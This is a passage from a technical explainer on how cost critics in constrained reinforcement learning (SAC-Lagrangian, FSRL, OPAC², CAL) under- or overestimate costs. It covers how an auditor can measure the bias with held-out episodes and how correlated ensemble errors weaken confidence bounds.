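For λ, FSRL uses an entry named "cost" in the training statistics. The name suggests a measured cost, but a comment in the code calls the value an estimation, so an auditor should trace what the training loop puts there. The library then applies a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard rule in engineering for holding a quantity at a set value. With the default settings in FSRL, λ is the sum of three terms, or zero if that sum is negative:

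- 0.05 times the current excess over the limit;
- 0.0005 times the accumulated excess, which cannot fall below zero;
- 0.1 times any increase in the excess since the last update.

If the hopper's cost stays at 35 against a limit of 25 for 100 updates, the current excess contributes 0.5 and the accumulated excess another 0.5, so λ is 1. When the cost returns to 25, only the accumulated part remains, and it stops changing because the cost equals the limit. A constant error in the critic therefore doesn't affect where training settles, provided the "cost" entry is a measured cost.

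Neither library updates λ from the critic's average estimate, as step 6 above does. Two agents called SAC-Lagrangian can therefore respond differently to the same critic bias, so an auditor has to read the multiplier update before predicting the bias's effect.

FSRL's DoubleCritic takes the minimum of two estimates, which is pessimistic for rewards but optimistic for costs. OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic* explains that SAC uses the minimum of two reward estimates in its policy update. An action therefore gets a high value only if both networks rate it highly. With costs, lower is better, so the minimum favors the more optimistic estimate. Suppose two networks estimate the cost of a fast push-off at 2.0 and 3.2, and the limit is 2.5. The push-off looks safe under the minimum but unsafe under the maximum.

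Where a reward critic uses the lower of two estimates, a cost critic should therefore use the higher. Even if each network is right on average, the lower estimate is too low on average whenever they disagree, before the policy has selected any actions. A programmer who reuses a reward critic for cost can introduce this bias without getting an error message. In FSRL, code that treats the first value from the prediction method as a cost gets the lower, optimistic estimate. An auditor should check which returned values are used in the policy loss and the cost target.

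### Which errors experience corrects

Ordinary training corrects underestimated costs more readily than overestimated ones. Trying an action whose cost is underestimated produces the data that raises the estimate, but it also causes at least one violation. In the previous section's table of values, where the learning rate is 0.1, an estimate of 1.5 for a push-off with a true cost of 3.5 needs seven updates to rise above the limit of 2.5. A program with a replay buffer can reuse one violation for several updates, so it may need fewer than seven violations. But the policy can then move to another push-off whose cost the critic still underestimates, and the process starts again.

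An overestimated cost can persist because the policy avoids the action and so collects no data that would lower the estimate. SAC's randomness gives some protection, since the policy may still occasionally try the action. With fixed critics and λ = 1, overestimating an action's cost by 3 divides its relative probability by exp(3/β). This factor is about 20 at β = 1 but more than 3 million at β = 0.2, where the robot will hardly ever try the action. Even then, old transitions in the buffer and data on similar actions may correct the estimate.

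The multiplier can help here too. If avoiding the action keeps the measured cost below the limit, λ falls and the overestimate has less effect. At λ = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the factor is only about 4.5, so the robot tries the action again fairly often. If λ is updated from the critic's estimates instead, a general overestimate can prevent this fall by making the cost appear to be at the limit already.

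A policy tries actions whose reward the critic overestimates, just as it tries actions whose cost the critic underestimates. It avoids actions whose reward is underestimated. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimating reward to overestimating it, because the policy update does not propagate underestimated values. The same reasoning favors overestimating cost.

Discovering an underestimated cost by trial can do more harm than discovering an overestimated reward. An agent that tries an action with an overestimated reward loses some reward, which is often acceptable in exchange for the information, whereas trying an action with an underestimated cost may break something or hurt someone. Overestimating costs avoids this harm but sacrifices reward. That loss is hard to see because the log shows a cost safely below the limit but not the reward the agent could have earned.

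### Errors that weigh unequally on reward and cost

Value errors can upset the balance between reward and cost even without a cost limit. In *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023) studied agents whose single reward combines positive incentives with negative costs. They argue that a critic's errors affect the two terms unequally. Off-policy agents put too much weight on their earliest experience, when an unskilled agent can influence some terms much more easily than others. The policy may then concentrate on those terms and neglect the ones meant to balance them.

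Unequal errors in estimating incentives and penalties are more harmful when the two compete. Suppose a route has incentives of 10 and penalties of 9, for a net value of 1. If the critic underestimates both by 20%, the estimated net value is 0.8 and the route still looks worthwhile. If it underestimates only the incentives by 20%, the estimate is −1 and the policy avoids the route.

Markowitz and colleagues tested the argument in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that navigate among obstacles. They trained SAC and TD3, the deterministic algorithm that Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, in 24 configurations with five runs each. They compared both with their own algorithm, OPAC². For each agent, they measured how much its costs changed relative to its incentives over the first 200,000 steps.

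SAC and TD3 typically collected incentives well only when they nearly ignored cost. Otherwise, they tended to prioritize cost more than OPAC² did. They matched OPAC²'s total reward only in runs where they had adjusted cost and incentives early on in about the same proportion as OPAC². This correlation across runs is consistent with the argument about early experience but doesn't prove it.

Markowitz and colleagues also compared the critics' estimates with actual discounted returns. SAC and TD3 underestimated total value in every environment with the two simpler robots, but results for a four-legged robot varied. These agents tended to be too cautious. In contrast, Wu and colleagues found that SAC-Lagrangian underestimated cost and exceeded its cost limit.

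Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates may explain the caution. When cost is subtracted from the reward, a lower estimate can mean a higher cost, so the minimum is pessimistic about cost as well as the rest of the reward. If a programmer moves cost to its own critics as a positive number, still taking the minimum makes the estimate optimistic about cost.

Resetting the policy and critics to fresh weights every 200,000 steps, while keeping the stored experience, lowered the prediction error on transitions outside the buffer. In many cases, SAC and TD3 could not learn without these resets. But a freshly initialised policy has to learn to avoid obstacles again, and Markowitz and colleagues warn that resets could be inappropriate where cumulative cost matters. They note that other researchers have reduced this problem by training offline on stored data after each reset. Resets did not help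 OPAC² and typically made its learning worse.

OPAC² changes the policy update. SAC moves each sampled action along the slope of the critic. OPAC² instead calculates the action's advantage, which is its estimated value minus the average value of the state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The constrained version uses separate critics for reward and cost:

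A(s, a) = Q̂_r(s, a) − V̂_r(s) − λ[Q̂_c(s, a) − V̂_c(s)]

The networks V̂_r and V̂_c estimate the average reward value and cost value of a state. Subtracting V̂_c from Q̂_c removes any offset they share, so the policy update depends only on differences between actions. Updating the multiplier from the average cost measured in the latest training epoch corrects the overall cost level.

The policy updates of OPAC² and SAC are more alike than Markowitz and colleagues suggest when they describe OPAC² as not maximising Q. If the critic is fixed and the policy is stochastic, both updates point on average toward a higher expected Q estimate, leaving aside the entropy term and the scaling of advantages. OPAC² still gives too high an advantage to an action whose cost the critic underestimates, so the selection effect remains.

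OPAC² differs in that it has noisier updates, rescales its advantages and learns its targets through the separate V̂ networks. Any of these could account for its smaller value errors. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that the noise may help by keeping the policy from settling too quickly on one term.

In their constrained experiments, Markowitz and colleagues set the cost limit at half the cost of an agent trained on-policy without regard to cost. SAC, TD3 and OPAC² all reached this limit, and OPAC² earned the most reward in every environment tested. We would expect this pattern if the SAC and TD3 versions also updated the multiplier λ from measured costs, because λ would then hold the true cost at the limit and the remaining errors would reduce the reward. The experiments do not show whether any critic underestimated cost, because Markowitz and colleagues report the size of the cost critics'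 prediction errors but not their direction.

They gave SAC and TD3 two cost networks each because adding the second network increased reward in every comparison while costs stayed similar. In their appendix on this choice, they do not specify whether the agents used the lower or the higher estimate. If the agents used the lower one, part of the extra reward could come from underestimating cost, while the measured costs kept λ high enough to keep costs within the limit.

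On ten control tasks without cost terms, OPAC² scored lower than SAC overall and about the same as TD3. Markowitz and colleagues expected this, because SAC's policy updates are probably less noisy. They recommend OPAC²'s type of update for problems where incentives and costs compete, including constrained problems.

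## Measuring the bias of a cost critic

To measure a cost critic's bias, an auditor has to run the current policy and compare the critic's estimate for each state the policy visits with the discounted cost that follows. A training log usually shows both the critic's estimates and the episode costs, but subtracting one from the other does not give the bias, because the two are on different scales and often cover different states.

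1. Save a checkpoint of the policy and the cost critic, and stop updating both.

2. Run the saved policy for many episodes in a separate copy of the simulator. Keep these episodes out of the replay buffer and out of the multiplier update.

3. Work backwards through each episode with G_t = c_t + γG_{t+1}, where G_t is the discounted cost from step t onward.

4. Subtract G_t from the critic's estimate Q̂_c(s_t, a_t) at each step. Average the differences within each episode, and then across episodes. A negative result means that the critic underestimates cost.

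5. Repeat this for checkpoints from every stage of training.

The separation in step 2 matters because an agent that learns from its own test episodes can look safer than it is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), which trains an agent from images, also excludes evaluation episodes from all learning, including the adjustment of λ.

### States, actions and horizon

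The auditor should measure the bias at the states that the current policy visits, using the same states for the estimates and the observed costs. Suppose the hopper takes 50 steps to get up to speed and then exceeds the threshold on one step in 40. Its discounted cost is about 2.5 once it is up to speed, but only about 1.5 from the starting position. If the auditor averaged a perfect critic's estimates over the states at full speed and subtracted the discounted cost from the start, the critic would appear to overestimate by 1, and the same mistake could hide an underestimate of 1.

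The actions used to measure the bias should be sampled from the policy, because the critic's targets use sampled next actions. Test runs often use the policy's average action instead, which amounts to a different policy with a different cost. The measured error would then mix the critic's bias with the effect of removing the randomness.

A time limit on episodes cuts the discounted sum short. At step 950 of a 1,000-step episode, G_t includes only 50 costs, while a critic that bootstraps past the time limit estimates the sum as if the episode never ended. For a hopper that speeds at an even rate and just meets its cost limit, the average of G_t over all 1,000 steps is about 2.25 instead of 2.5, so a critic that is too low by 0.25 would appear unbiased. The auditor can let the simulator run past the time limit or leave the last steps of each episode out of the average. Leaving out 460 steps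 keeps the missing part of the sum below 1% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.975, which Li and colleagues use for navigation tasks, 182 steps are enough. Episodes that end in a fall need no such correction if the critic's target also treats the fall as the end of the episode.

Some programs also rescale costs for training, as Gao and colleagues do to keep learning stable. The auditor must then convert the critic's output back to the environment's units before subtracting G_t.

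### How many episodes

Neighbouring states in an episode share most of their future costs, so a thousand states from one episode give much less information than a thousand independent measurements. The auditor should therefore treat each episode's average error as one observation. The standard error of the bias is the standard deviation of these averages divided by the square root of the number of episodes.

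Measuring the bias takes many more episodes when costs are rare. If a navigation robot has a collision in 2% of episodes, and each collision adds 5 to the discounted cost from the starting state, the true average cost is 0.1 and the standard deviation between episodes is 0.7.

| Episodes | Expected collisions | Standard error | Chance of seeing no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.070 | 13% |
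| 1,000 | 20 | 0.022 | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.007 | practically zero |

If the critic estimates a cost of 0.05 when the true cost is 0.10, its bias of −0.05 is smaller than the standard error for 100 episodes. In 13% of 100-episode measurements, the robot has no collisions, so the critic appears to overestimate the cost. With 1,000 episodes, the bias is a little over two standard errors. The relative error of the measured cost is about one divided by the square root of the number of collisions, so the number of costly episodes indicates precision better than the total number of episodes.

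Measurements on this scale require a lot of simulation. A thousand episodes of 1,000 steps take a million simulator steps, a tenth of what Gao and colleagues used to train each agent. On a physical robot, the measurement could also cause real harm, because the policy may turn out to be unsafe.

Checking the Bellman residual, the difference between a critic's estimate and its bootstrapped target, takes less computation because it needs no long runs. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the size of these residuals for cost critics on trajectories unlike the training data. However, a critic with small residuals can still have a large bias. If the hopper's critic is too low by 2 everywhere, its targets are too low by 1.98, and the average residual is 0.02.

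### Published measurements

Wu and colleagues measured the bias of the cost critic in plain SAC-Lagrangian on two example tasks. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs, and compared this average with the critic's estimate. They found that the critic severely underestimated costs and that the policy satisfied the constraints poorly. They plot the difference between the average and the estimate but don't give its numerical value in the text.

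Wu and colleagues also do not specify at which states they averaged the critic's output. If they used states from the buffer and summed the discounted costs from the start of each episode, the comparison would have the mismatch described above. On a velocity task, where the robot starts from rest, the mismatch would tend to hide underestimation. On a navigation task, the direction of the bias would depend on where the hazards are. A hundred episodes should be plenty for their velocity tasks, because every step has a cost, but the sampling error could be large where costs are rare.

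Gao and colleagues tested two on-policy methods, using 1,000 episodes per measurement. The first, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), limits how far each update can move the policy and predicts the update's effect on cost. The second, PID-Lagrangian, sets λ with the kind of controller found in FSRL. Both consistently and significantly underestimated cost during training, across several environments. Like Wu and colleagues, they report the sizes of the underestimates only in plots.

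Both methods are on-policy, so the reuse of old data cannot be the only cause of underestimation. Selection and slow learning are other possible explanations. A critic that learns too slowly to keep up with a changing policy will underestimate cost while the true cost is rising and overestimate it while the true cost is falling. Slow learning alone is therefore a poor explanation for an underestimate that persists throughout training.

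Li and colleagues plotted the bias of five off-policy methods, including their own, on five navigation tasks. They trained each method ten times and computed the bias from the critics' outputs and from recorded evaluation episodes. The cost limit was 10 per 400-step episode, which converts to 1.0 on the critic's scale at γ = 0.975. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost, and the agents broke the limit in both training and test episodes. Later, the bias of Li and colleagues' own method approached zero. They describe the other methods as too cautious or unstable.

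All five methods include a mechanism for raising their cost estimates, so early underestimation can persist despite such mechanisms when costs are sparse. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, rather than exploration, is the main bottleneck in these tasks, citing their finding that changing the exploration strategy made little difference there. The timing of the violations is weaker evidence, because an untrained policy runs into hazards whatever its critic estimates, and an untrained critic's estimates start near zero. Violations and underestimation would therefore coincide early in training even if neither caused the other.

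The study of learning from pixels gives more direct evidence that bias affects safety. When λ depended on the critic, the bias prevented the agent from learning safe policies, and the techniques of Fujimoto and colleagues did not fix this. Adjusting λ with costs measured under the current policy was stable at a low enough learning rate. The paper attributes the bias to three causes, which it does not separate: images that reveal only part of the state, off-policy learning, and targets that bootstrap after a single step.

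### What the average hides

An average bias of zero can hide large errors of opposite sign. Suppose the critic overestimates the hopper's cost by 1 in the air and underestimates it by 1 on the ground. If the robot spends equal time in each, the average bias is zero. Step 6 of the training loop then uses the correct average, but step 5 still adjusts the policy using the wrong costs.

A cost critic can be expected to overestimate some costs and underestimate others. *C-MCTS* (2023) describes a planner that searches a tree of possible actions and uses a safety critic to cut off costly branches. The paper includes a proof that this critic overestimates the cost of some state-action pairs and underestimates the cost of others. Its setting is different, though, because the critic has to work in a more realistic simulator.

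An auditor can find such errors by splitting the measurements into groups, for example by distance from the nearest hazard or by the size of the critic's estimate. The groups must not depend on the observed cost G_t, because a high-G_t group contains the episodes whose costs were high by chance, and even a perfect critic would appear to underestimate there.

The average also hides differences between actions. The selection effect predicts a lower error at the action the policy chooses than at other actions in the same state. The replay buffer cannot settle this on its own, because the costs recorded after a stored action came from an older policy. The auditor needs to save complete simulator states with some of the stored transitions, reset the simulator to those states, and run it many times from each one. Half the runs begin with an action from the current policy and half with the stored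 action. After the first action, every run follows the current policy. The result is the difference

Δ = bias at the policy's actions − bias at the stored actions

In the earlier example with ten push-offs and λ = 1, the chosen push-off has an average error of −1.09 and the other nine average +0.12. If the stored actions are spread over those nine, Δ is −1.21. Suppose the critic is also undertrained and underestimates the cost of every push-off by a further 1. The errors become −2.09 and −0.88, but Δ is still −1.21. If undertraining is the only problem, both errors are −1 and Δ is zero.

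Δ could also be negative because the critic gives low estimates for any unfamiliar action, and it has trained on the stored action but never on the policy's. A third set of runs can check for this by starting with an action that is as far from the stored one as the policy's action is, but in a random direction. If the policy is exploiting errors, its actions should have lower signed errors than these equally unfamiliar ones.

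Wu, Gao, Li and their colleagues did not run this comparison, and no other published study of a cost critic appears to have done so. Their measurements show that critics underestimate cost, but not how much of the bias comes from selection.

### Telling underestimation from other faults

In a program that updates λ from the critic's estimates, underestimation leaves this pattern in the log:

- the critic's average over the training batch is at or below d;
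- the measured episode cost stays above the episode limit;
- λ is steady or falling.

In a program that updates λ from measured costs, such as OmniSafe's SAC-Lagrangian, λ rises instead. The auditor then needs the critic's estimates, as well as λ and the episode cost, to tell whether the critic is the cause.

Several other faults keep the measured training cost above the limit. The table shows the signs of each one when the program updates λ using the critic's cost estimates.

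| Cause | Critic's batch average | Bias at visited states | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic underestimates cost | at or below d | negative | steady or falling |
| Programmer set d too high | at or below d | near zero | steady or falling |
| Batch states have lower costs than visited states | at or below d | near zero | steady or falling |
| λ moves too slowly | above d | near zero | rising |
| Extra exploration noise in training only | at or below d | near zero without the noise | steady or falling |

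The log alone does not show whether the critic underestimates costs or the limit is wrong, because the critic's estimate is within the limit in both cases. It is easy to set the wrong limit when changing the discount factor. In Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, converting the limit of 10 with γ = 0.99 instead of 0.975 gives 2.46 rather than 1.0, so the robot could incur about two and a half times the permitted cost even with a perfect critic.

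Exploration noise creates a gap between training and test costs. Li and colleagues' agent, for example, deliberately shifts its actions while collecting data. The auditor can run the same checkpoint with and without the shift. If the cost exceeds the limit only with the shift, exploration caused the excess.

These faults can occur together, and a simple sum shows how much each contributes. Write G_v for the average discounted cost over visited states, Q̂_v for the critic's average over the same states and actions, and Q̂_b for its average over the batch. Then

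G_v − d = (G_v − Q̂_v) + (Q̂_v − Q̂_b) + (Q̂_b − d)

Suppose the hopper speeds on 50 steps per episode, so that G_v is 5.0, while Q̂_v is 3.4 and both Q̂_b and d are 2.5. G_v then exceeds d by 2.5, of which 1.6 comes from the critic's underestimation and 0.9 from the difference between visited and stored states. The last term, Q̂_b − d, is zero, so giving λ more time to adjust would not help. Correcting the critic only at the visited states would still leave the mismatch between those states and the ones in the batch.

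### When the bias is under control

A low measured cost does not show that the critic is accurate. In Li and colleagues' humanoid task, none of the baselines made the robot walk fast enough to reach the speed threshold, so their costs were near zero whatever the critic estimated. An auditor should therefore set separate requirements for the critic's bias, the test cost and the training cost before looking at the results.

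A reasonable tolerance for the bias is 10% of d, which for the hopper is 0.25, or 2.5 speeding steps per episode. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval should stay above −0.25 at every checkpoint covered by the claim. This should hold in each training run separately, and for high-cost groups of states as well as overall. Overestimation does not break this rule, but the auditor should report it because it may be reducing the agent's reward.

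To measure the test cost, the auditor should run new episodes with the action rule that the deployed agent will use. The upper confidence bound on the average undiscounted episode cost should be below the episode limit. If the hopper's episode cost has a standard deviation of 15, the standard error over 100 episodes is 1.5, and the one-sided 95% bound is about 2.5 above the average. The measured average must then be about 22.5 or less to show that the policy meets a limit of 25. A policy whose true average cost is exactly 25 will fail this test about 95% of the time, however many episodes the auditor runs, so the engineer should train toward a slightly lower limit.

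The training cost needs its own test, because a critic can underestimate cost early and become accurate only after the agent has caused harm. Li and colleagues apply the same limit to data collection and testing. Wu and colleagues divide the training episodes into four consecutive quarters and plot the costs of each. The auditor can use the same division and require the average cost to be within the limit in every quarter. If the first quarter fails, the claim can cover only the later ones.

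Very strict limits can require more test episodes than most studies run. In Li and colleagues' driving tasks, an unsafe event costs 10 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, which allows one event per thousand episodes. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 episodes without an event. Li and colleagues ran 2,000 for each method, too few to demonstrate compliance even if no events had occurred. The safest agent at the intersection had 12 collisions and left the road twice, for an average cost of 0.07. It is unsurprising that this exceeds the limit, because they chose a limit near zero to keep the agents above it during training.

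## Double critics and ensembles that estimate cost high

An engineer whose cost critic estimates too low can train a second critic and use the higher of the two estimates. Suppose both critics estimate the cost of the same push-off, with independent normal errors that have mean zero and standard deviation σ. On average, the higher estimate is then σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, above the true cost, and the lower one is the same amount below it. If σ is 1 on the hopper's scale, where the limit is 2.5, switching from the lower estimate to the higher one raises the average estimate by about 1.13.

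Some programmers deliberately use the lower of two cost estimates in training targets. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) describes an agent with two safety critics that does this to prevent overestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced the technique for reward, but when applied to cost it errs toward underestimation, which is unsafe.

### The maximum as an upper confidence bound

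The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them:

max(Q̂₁, Q̂₂) = (Q̂₁ + Q̂₂)/2 + |Q̂₁ − Q̂₂|/2

Half the gap is also the population standard deviation of the two numbers, the version that divides by the number of values. So the maximum of two critics is a special case of the upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a multiple k of the critics' standard deviation to their mean:

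Q̂_UCB(s, a) = mean of Q̂₁ … Q̂_E + k × standard deviation of Q̂₁ … Q̂_E

Here E is the number of critics. With two critics, k = 1 gives the maximum, k = −1 the minimum and k = 0 the mean. If the critics estimate the cost of a fast push-off at 2.0 and 3.2, the mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so k = 1 gives 3.2.

An auditor should check which standard deviation the code computes. By default, PyTorch's function divides by E − 1 instead of E. With two critics, that makes the standard deviation 41% larger, so k = 1 gives 3.45 in the example. With four critics, it is 15% larger.

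If the critics' errors are independent, the maximum overestimates cost by 1.03σ on average with four critics and 1.54σ with ten, and the overestimate keeps growing as more are added. *UNIQ* (2026) covers the mirror-image case, the minimum over reward critics, and reports that its underestimate grows roughly as √(2 log N) for N critics. The UCB's overestimate levels off at kσ, so the engineer can add critics for accuracy without making the agent much more cautious.

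### Conservative Augmented Lagrangian

Wu and colleagues added the bound to soft actor-critic to make Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL). It uses four cost critics for the velocity tasks and six for the Safety Gym navigation tasks. The multiple k is 0.5 in every task except PointPush1, where it is 0.8. CAL also adds a quadratic penalty that stabilizes training, and it makes more updates per environment step than the methods it was compared with.

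CAL's cost critics have the same architecture and train on the same data, and only their initial weights differ. Wu and colleagues call them bootstrapped, which in statistics usually means that each model gets its own random resample of the data, but CAL does not resample.

The pseudocode performs these updates on each batch:

1. The policy moves toward actions with high estimated reward and a low UCB on cost.

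2. Each cost critic i moves toward its own target, c + γQ̂′_i(s′, a′), where Q̂′_i is the slow-moving copy of that same critic. The target contains no standard deviation and no maximum.

3. The multiplier λ rises if the average UCB over the batch is above d and falls if it is below.

CAL therefore trains each critic to predict cost accurately, and raises the cost estimate only when it uses the critics' predictions.

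The pseudocode averages the UCB in step 3 over the stored actions in the batch, but the formal objective in the same paper uses actions from the current policy. The difference matters because the current policy selects actions partly for their low cost estimates, while the stored actions were chosen by older policies. An auditor should check which actions the code passes to the critics in this step.

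The pessimism is mild. If the critics' errors are independent, setting k = 0.5 raises the estimate by an average of 0.40σ for four critics and 0.43σ for six, compared with 0.56σ for taking the maximum of two. In theory, averaging the critics helps more than this added pessimism, because the mean of four independent errors has half the standard deviation of one.

### Pessimism in the policy, the multiplier or the target

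An algorithm can use a pessimistic cost estimate in the policy update, the multiplier update or the critics' bootstrapped targets. CAL uses one in the policy and multiplier updates.

The policy update depends only on differences between actions. If the critics' estimates differ equally for every push-off, the bound raises all the estimated costs by the same amount and the policy doesn't change. If the estimates differ more for fast push-offs, the policy moves toward slow ones. According to Wu and colleagues, the bound encourages actions with high reward and low uncertainty in their estimated cost.

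The multiplier update depends on the average level of the cost estimate. Suppose the critics' mean is too low by 1 and their standard deviation averages 0.8. With k = 0.5, λ settles when the mean plus 0.4 equals the limit of 2.5, so the estimated mean is 2.1 and the true cost is 3.1. The hopper then speeds on about 31 steps per episode, compared with 35 without the bound and the 25 that the limit allows. Setting k to 1.25 would remove the excess exactly, but the engineer would have to know the bias to choose that value.

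For the multiplier alone, using the bound is equivalent to lowering d by k times the average disagreement. This margin has an advantage over a fixed one because it shrinks as the critics' disagreement falls. Wu and colleagues rely on this to recover reward later in training. They report that the disagreement fell toward zero and the overestimated bound approached the measured cost.

Neither use of the bound directly prevents underestimation from accumulating in the critics. Each critic still trains on its own estimate at the next step, so a recurring offset of −0.05 can still grow toward −5. CAL reduces the offset indirectly, because the next action in the target comes from a policy that no longer follows a single critic's errors. Suppose a policy chooses among ten push-offs of equal true cost, the critics' errors are independent with σ = 1, and λ is so large that only cost affects the choice.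 A policy that follows one critic picks an action whose cost that critic underestimates by 1.54 on average. If the policy follows the mean of four critics, each critic's error at the chosen action averages −0.77. Adding half a standard deviation to the mean changes this average only to −0.73.

Pessimism in the target counteracts underestimation as it accumulates, but the pessimism accumulates too. Adding u to the target at every backup raises the cost estimate by an amount that grows toward γu/(1 − γ), or 99u at γ = 0.99. If u is a little over 0.025, the critic eventually estimates that a hopper that never speeds is at its cost limit of 2.5. The ideal raise would exactly cancel the downward offset at each step, but nobody knows that offset in advance.

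Gao and colleagues are less worried about overestimated costs in targets, because the policy avoids actions with high cost estimates, so those estimates rarely enter a target. This is a good argument when the critic overestimates the cost of only some actions, but not when the overestimation affects every action, because the policy then has no unaffected action to choose.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses pessimistic cost estimates both in the critics' targets and at deployment. Its agent has four cost critics. Each target uses the higher estimate of two critics drawn at random with replacement, so a quarter of the draws pick the same critic twice and add no pessimism. If the critics' errors are independent, targets rise by 0.42σ on average. At deployment, the agent uses the highest of all four estimates to decide whether an action is safe. The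 paper presents this maximum as a heuristic that makes underestimation less likely where the critics disagree, and doesn't claim that it guarantees an upper bound.

### CAL on simulated robots

Wu and colleagues tested CAL with six random seeds on nine tasks. Five were Safety Gym tasks in which a robot presses buttons or pushes a box, with costs for hitting obstacles or pressing the wrong button. The other four limited the speed of a simulated runner (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant and Humanoid) to half the speed an unconstrained PPO agent reached after a million samples.

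In training runs of 100,000 to 500,000 steps, CAL outperformed its three off-policy competitors: SAC-Lagrangian with a PID controller for λ, CVPO (Liu and colleagues), and the risk-averse WCSAC (Yang and colleagues). The on-policy methods trained for 5 million steps. CAL matched the best of them in reward on most tasks, though one earned more on several Safety Gym tasks. None of the on-policy methods stayed within the cost limit on every task.

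These comparisons test CAL as a whole. Wu and colleagues tested the bound more directly by varying only k, with values of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, on Hopper, PointButton2 and CarButton1. Larger values generally lowered cost in both training and testing, but values that were too large limited the reward. With k = 0, violations were much more frequent, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 the agent never settled on a policy that met the constraint.

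The k = 0 agent still averaged its critics' estimates. On these navigation tasks it had six critics, and if their errors had been independent, averaging would have cut the selection effect by about 60%. The agent still failed, which suggests that much of the error was common to all the critics, or that the remaining 40% of the effect was enough to push it over the cost limit.

The experiment also does not show why a positive k helped. The bound may have steered the policy away from actions with uncertain costs, or it may have only acted as a stricter limit. A run with k = 0 and a lower d would distinguish these explanations, but the published ablations do not include one. If a lower d did equally well, an engineer would not need to train several critics.

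Wu and colleagues also varied the number of critics. More critics generally lowered cost, but overall performance was not very sensitive to the number. The benefit was clearer on CarButton2, a harder task, than on Hopper or PointButton2. They advise choosing the number based on the task's difficulty and the available computing power.

### The advertising trial

CAL was also tested on a commercial advertising platform, where a policy bid for advertising slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers. The reward was what the advertisers paid, and the constraint required each advertiser's return on investment to reach a target. The platform collected 51.2 million bidding records a week for four weeks, and the policy was updated from the stored records only once a week. To make the comparison fairer, each advertiser switched among policies trained by the different algorithms.

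The table gives payments first and then the percentage rate at which the policy violated the return targets. CUP is an on-policy method.

| Method | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 270.23 / 30.43% | 96.38 / 25.51% | 0 / 22.57% | 25.61 / 22.70% |
| CVPO | 374.38 / 31.66% | 92.23 / 23.44% | 25.20 / 21.38% | 51.06 / 20.52% |
| CUP | 433.33 / 31.86% | 116.89 / 22.63% | 59.47 / 20.88% | 95.80 / 19.50% |
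| SAC with PID-controlled λ | 367.82 / 32.30% | 105.12 / 25.77% | 29.71 / 23.12% | 58.22 / 23.07% |
| CAL | 656.31 / 30.55% | 372.51 / 23.04% | 208.65 / 18.15% | 226.37 / 17.26% |

CAL had the highest payments every week. Its violation rate was the lowest in weeks 3 and 4, and narrowly the second lowest in weeks 1 and 2. Wu and colleagues normalised the payments to protect commercial data, and one entry is exactly zero, so the ratios between payments may not mean much, though their order should still hold.

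This is impressive for a live system, but it is weak evidence about cost underestimation. CAL still violated 17% of the targets in the last week. The constraint was on a ratio of two estimated values, so the ensemble affects it differently than in the hopper task. Wu and colleagues did not test CAL with k = 0 on the platform or report the critics' bias there, so the advantage could have come from any part of CAL.

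### When the critics share their errors

The standard deviation of an ensemble measures how much its critics disagree, which can be very different from how wrong they are. Suppose a fast push-off has a true cost of 3.5 and four critics estimate it at 2.1, 2.2, 2.2 and 2.3. The mean is 2.2 and the standard deviation is 0.07. The bound, which is the mean plus k standard deviations, is 2.24 with k = 0.5 and 2.34 with k = 2. Both are below the limit of 2.5, so the push-off looks safe. Raising the bound to the true cost would take a k of about 18.

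CAL's critics may make the same mistakes because they have the same architecture, train on the same transitions, and use next actions from the same policy. If the replay buffer contains no record of a hazard, none of them can learn about it. This may have happened on PointButton2, where costs are sparse and the bound did not overestimate cost early in training.

To see how much shared errors matter, split each critic's error into a part u that all critics share and a private part v_i. If the correlation between any two critics' errors is ρ, the shared part has variance ρσ² and the private part (1 − ρ)σ². Then:

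- the error of the mean has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/E;
- the critics' estimates have an expected variance of (1 − ρ)σ²(1 − 1/E).

Averaging reduces only the part of the error that is private to each critic, and the disagreement between critics reflects only that part. With four critics, σ = 1 and independent errors, the mean is typically off by 0.50 and the disagreement averages 0.80, so the disagreement overstates the error. With a correlation of 0.9 between errors, the mean is typically off by 0.96, but the disagreement averages only 0.25.

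Correlated errors make the "confidence bound" less reliable than its name suggests. For a fixed action, the bound from four critics with independent errors is above the true cost 77% of the time at k = 0.5 and 98% of the time at k = 2. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, those figures fall to 55% and 70%.

The policy makes this worse by selecting actions where the bound is low. The next table shows the average error of the estimate at the push-off with the lowest estimated cost, again using the ten push-offs of equal true cost, with σ = 1 and a large λ. The values are calculated on the assumption that errors are independent across push-offs.

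| Cost estimate | Independent critics | Correlation of 0.9 between critics |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | −1.54 | −1.54 |
| Minimum of two | −1.87 | −1.69 |
| Maximum of two | −0.67 | −1.34 |
| Mean of four | −0.77 | −1.48 |
| Mean of four plus 0.5 standard deviations | −0.41 | −1.36 |
| Mean of four plus 2 standard deviations | +0.37 | −1.01 |

CAL's setting removes almost three quarters of a single critic's bias when the critics' errors are independent, but only about an eighth when their correlation is 0.9. The k that would bring the average error to zero is about 1.2 in the first case and about 7.5 in the second. At k = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, going from two critics to an unlimited number changes the error only from −1.41 to −1.30. This would fit the low sensitivity to ensemble size that Wu and colleagues found, although a task easy enough for two critics would produce the same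 result.

### Measuring and reducing shared errors

Cost critics can give similar estimates without sharing errors, because they all follow the true cost as it changes from state to state. If the standard deviation of the true cost were three times that of each critic's errors, the critics' estimates would have a correlation of 0.9 even if their errors were independent.

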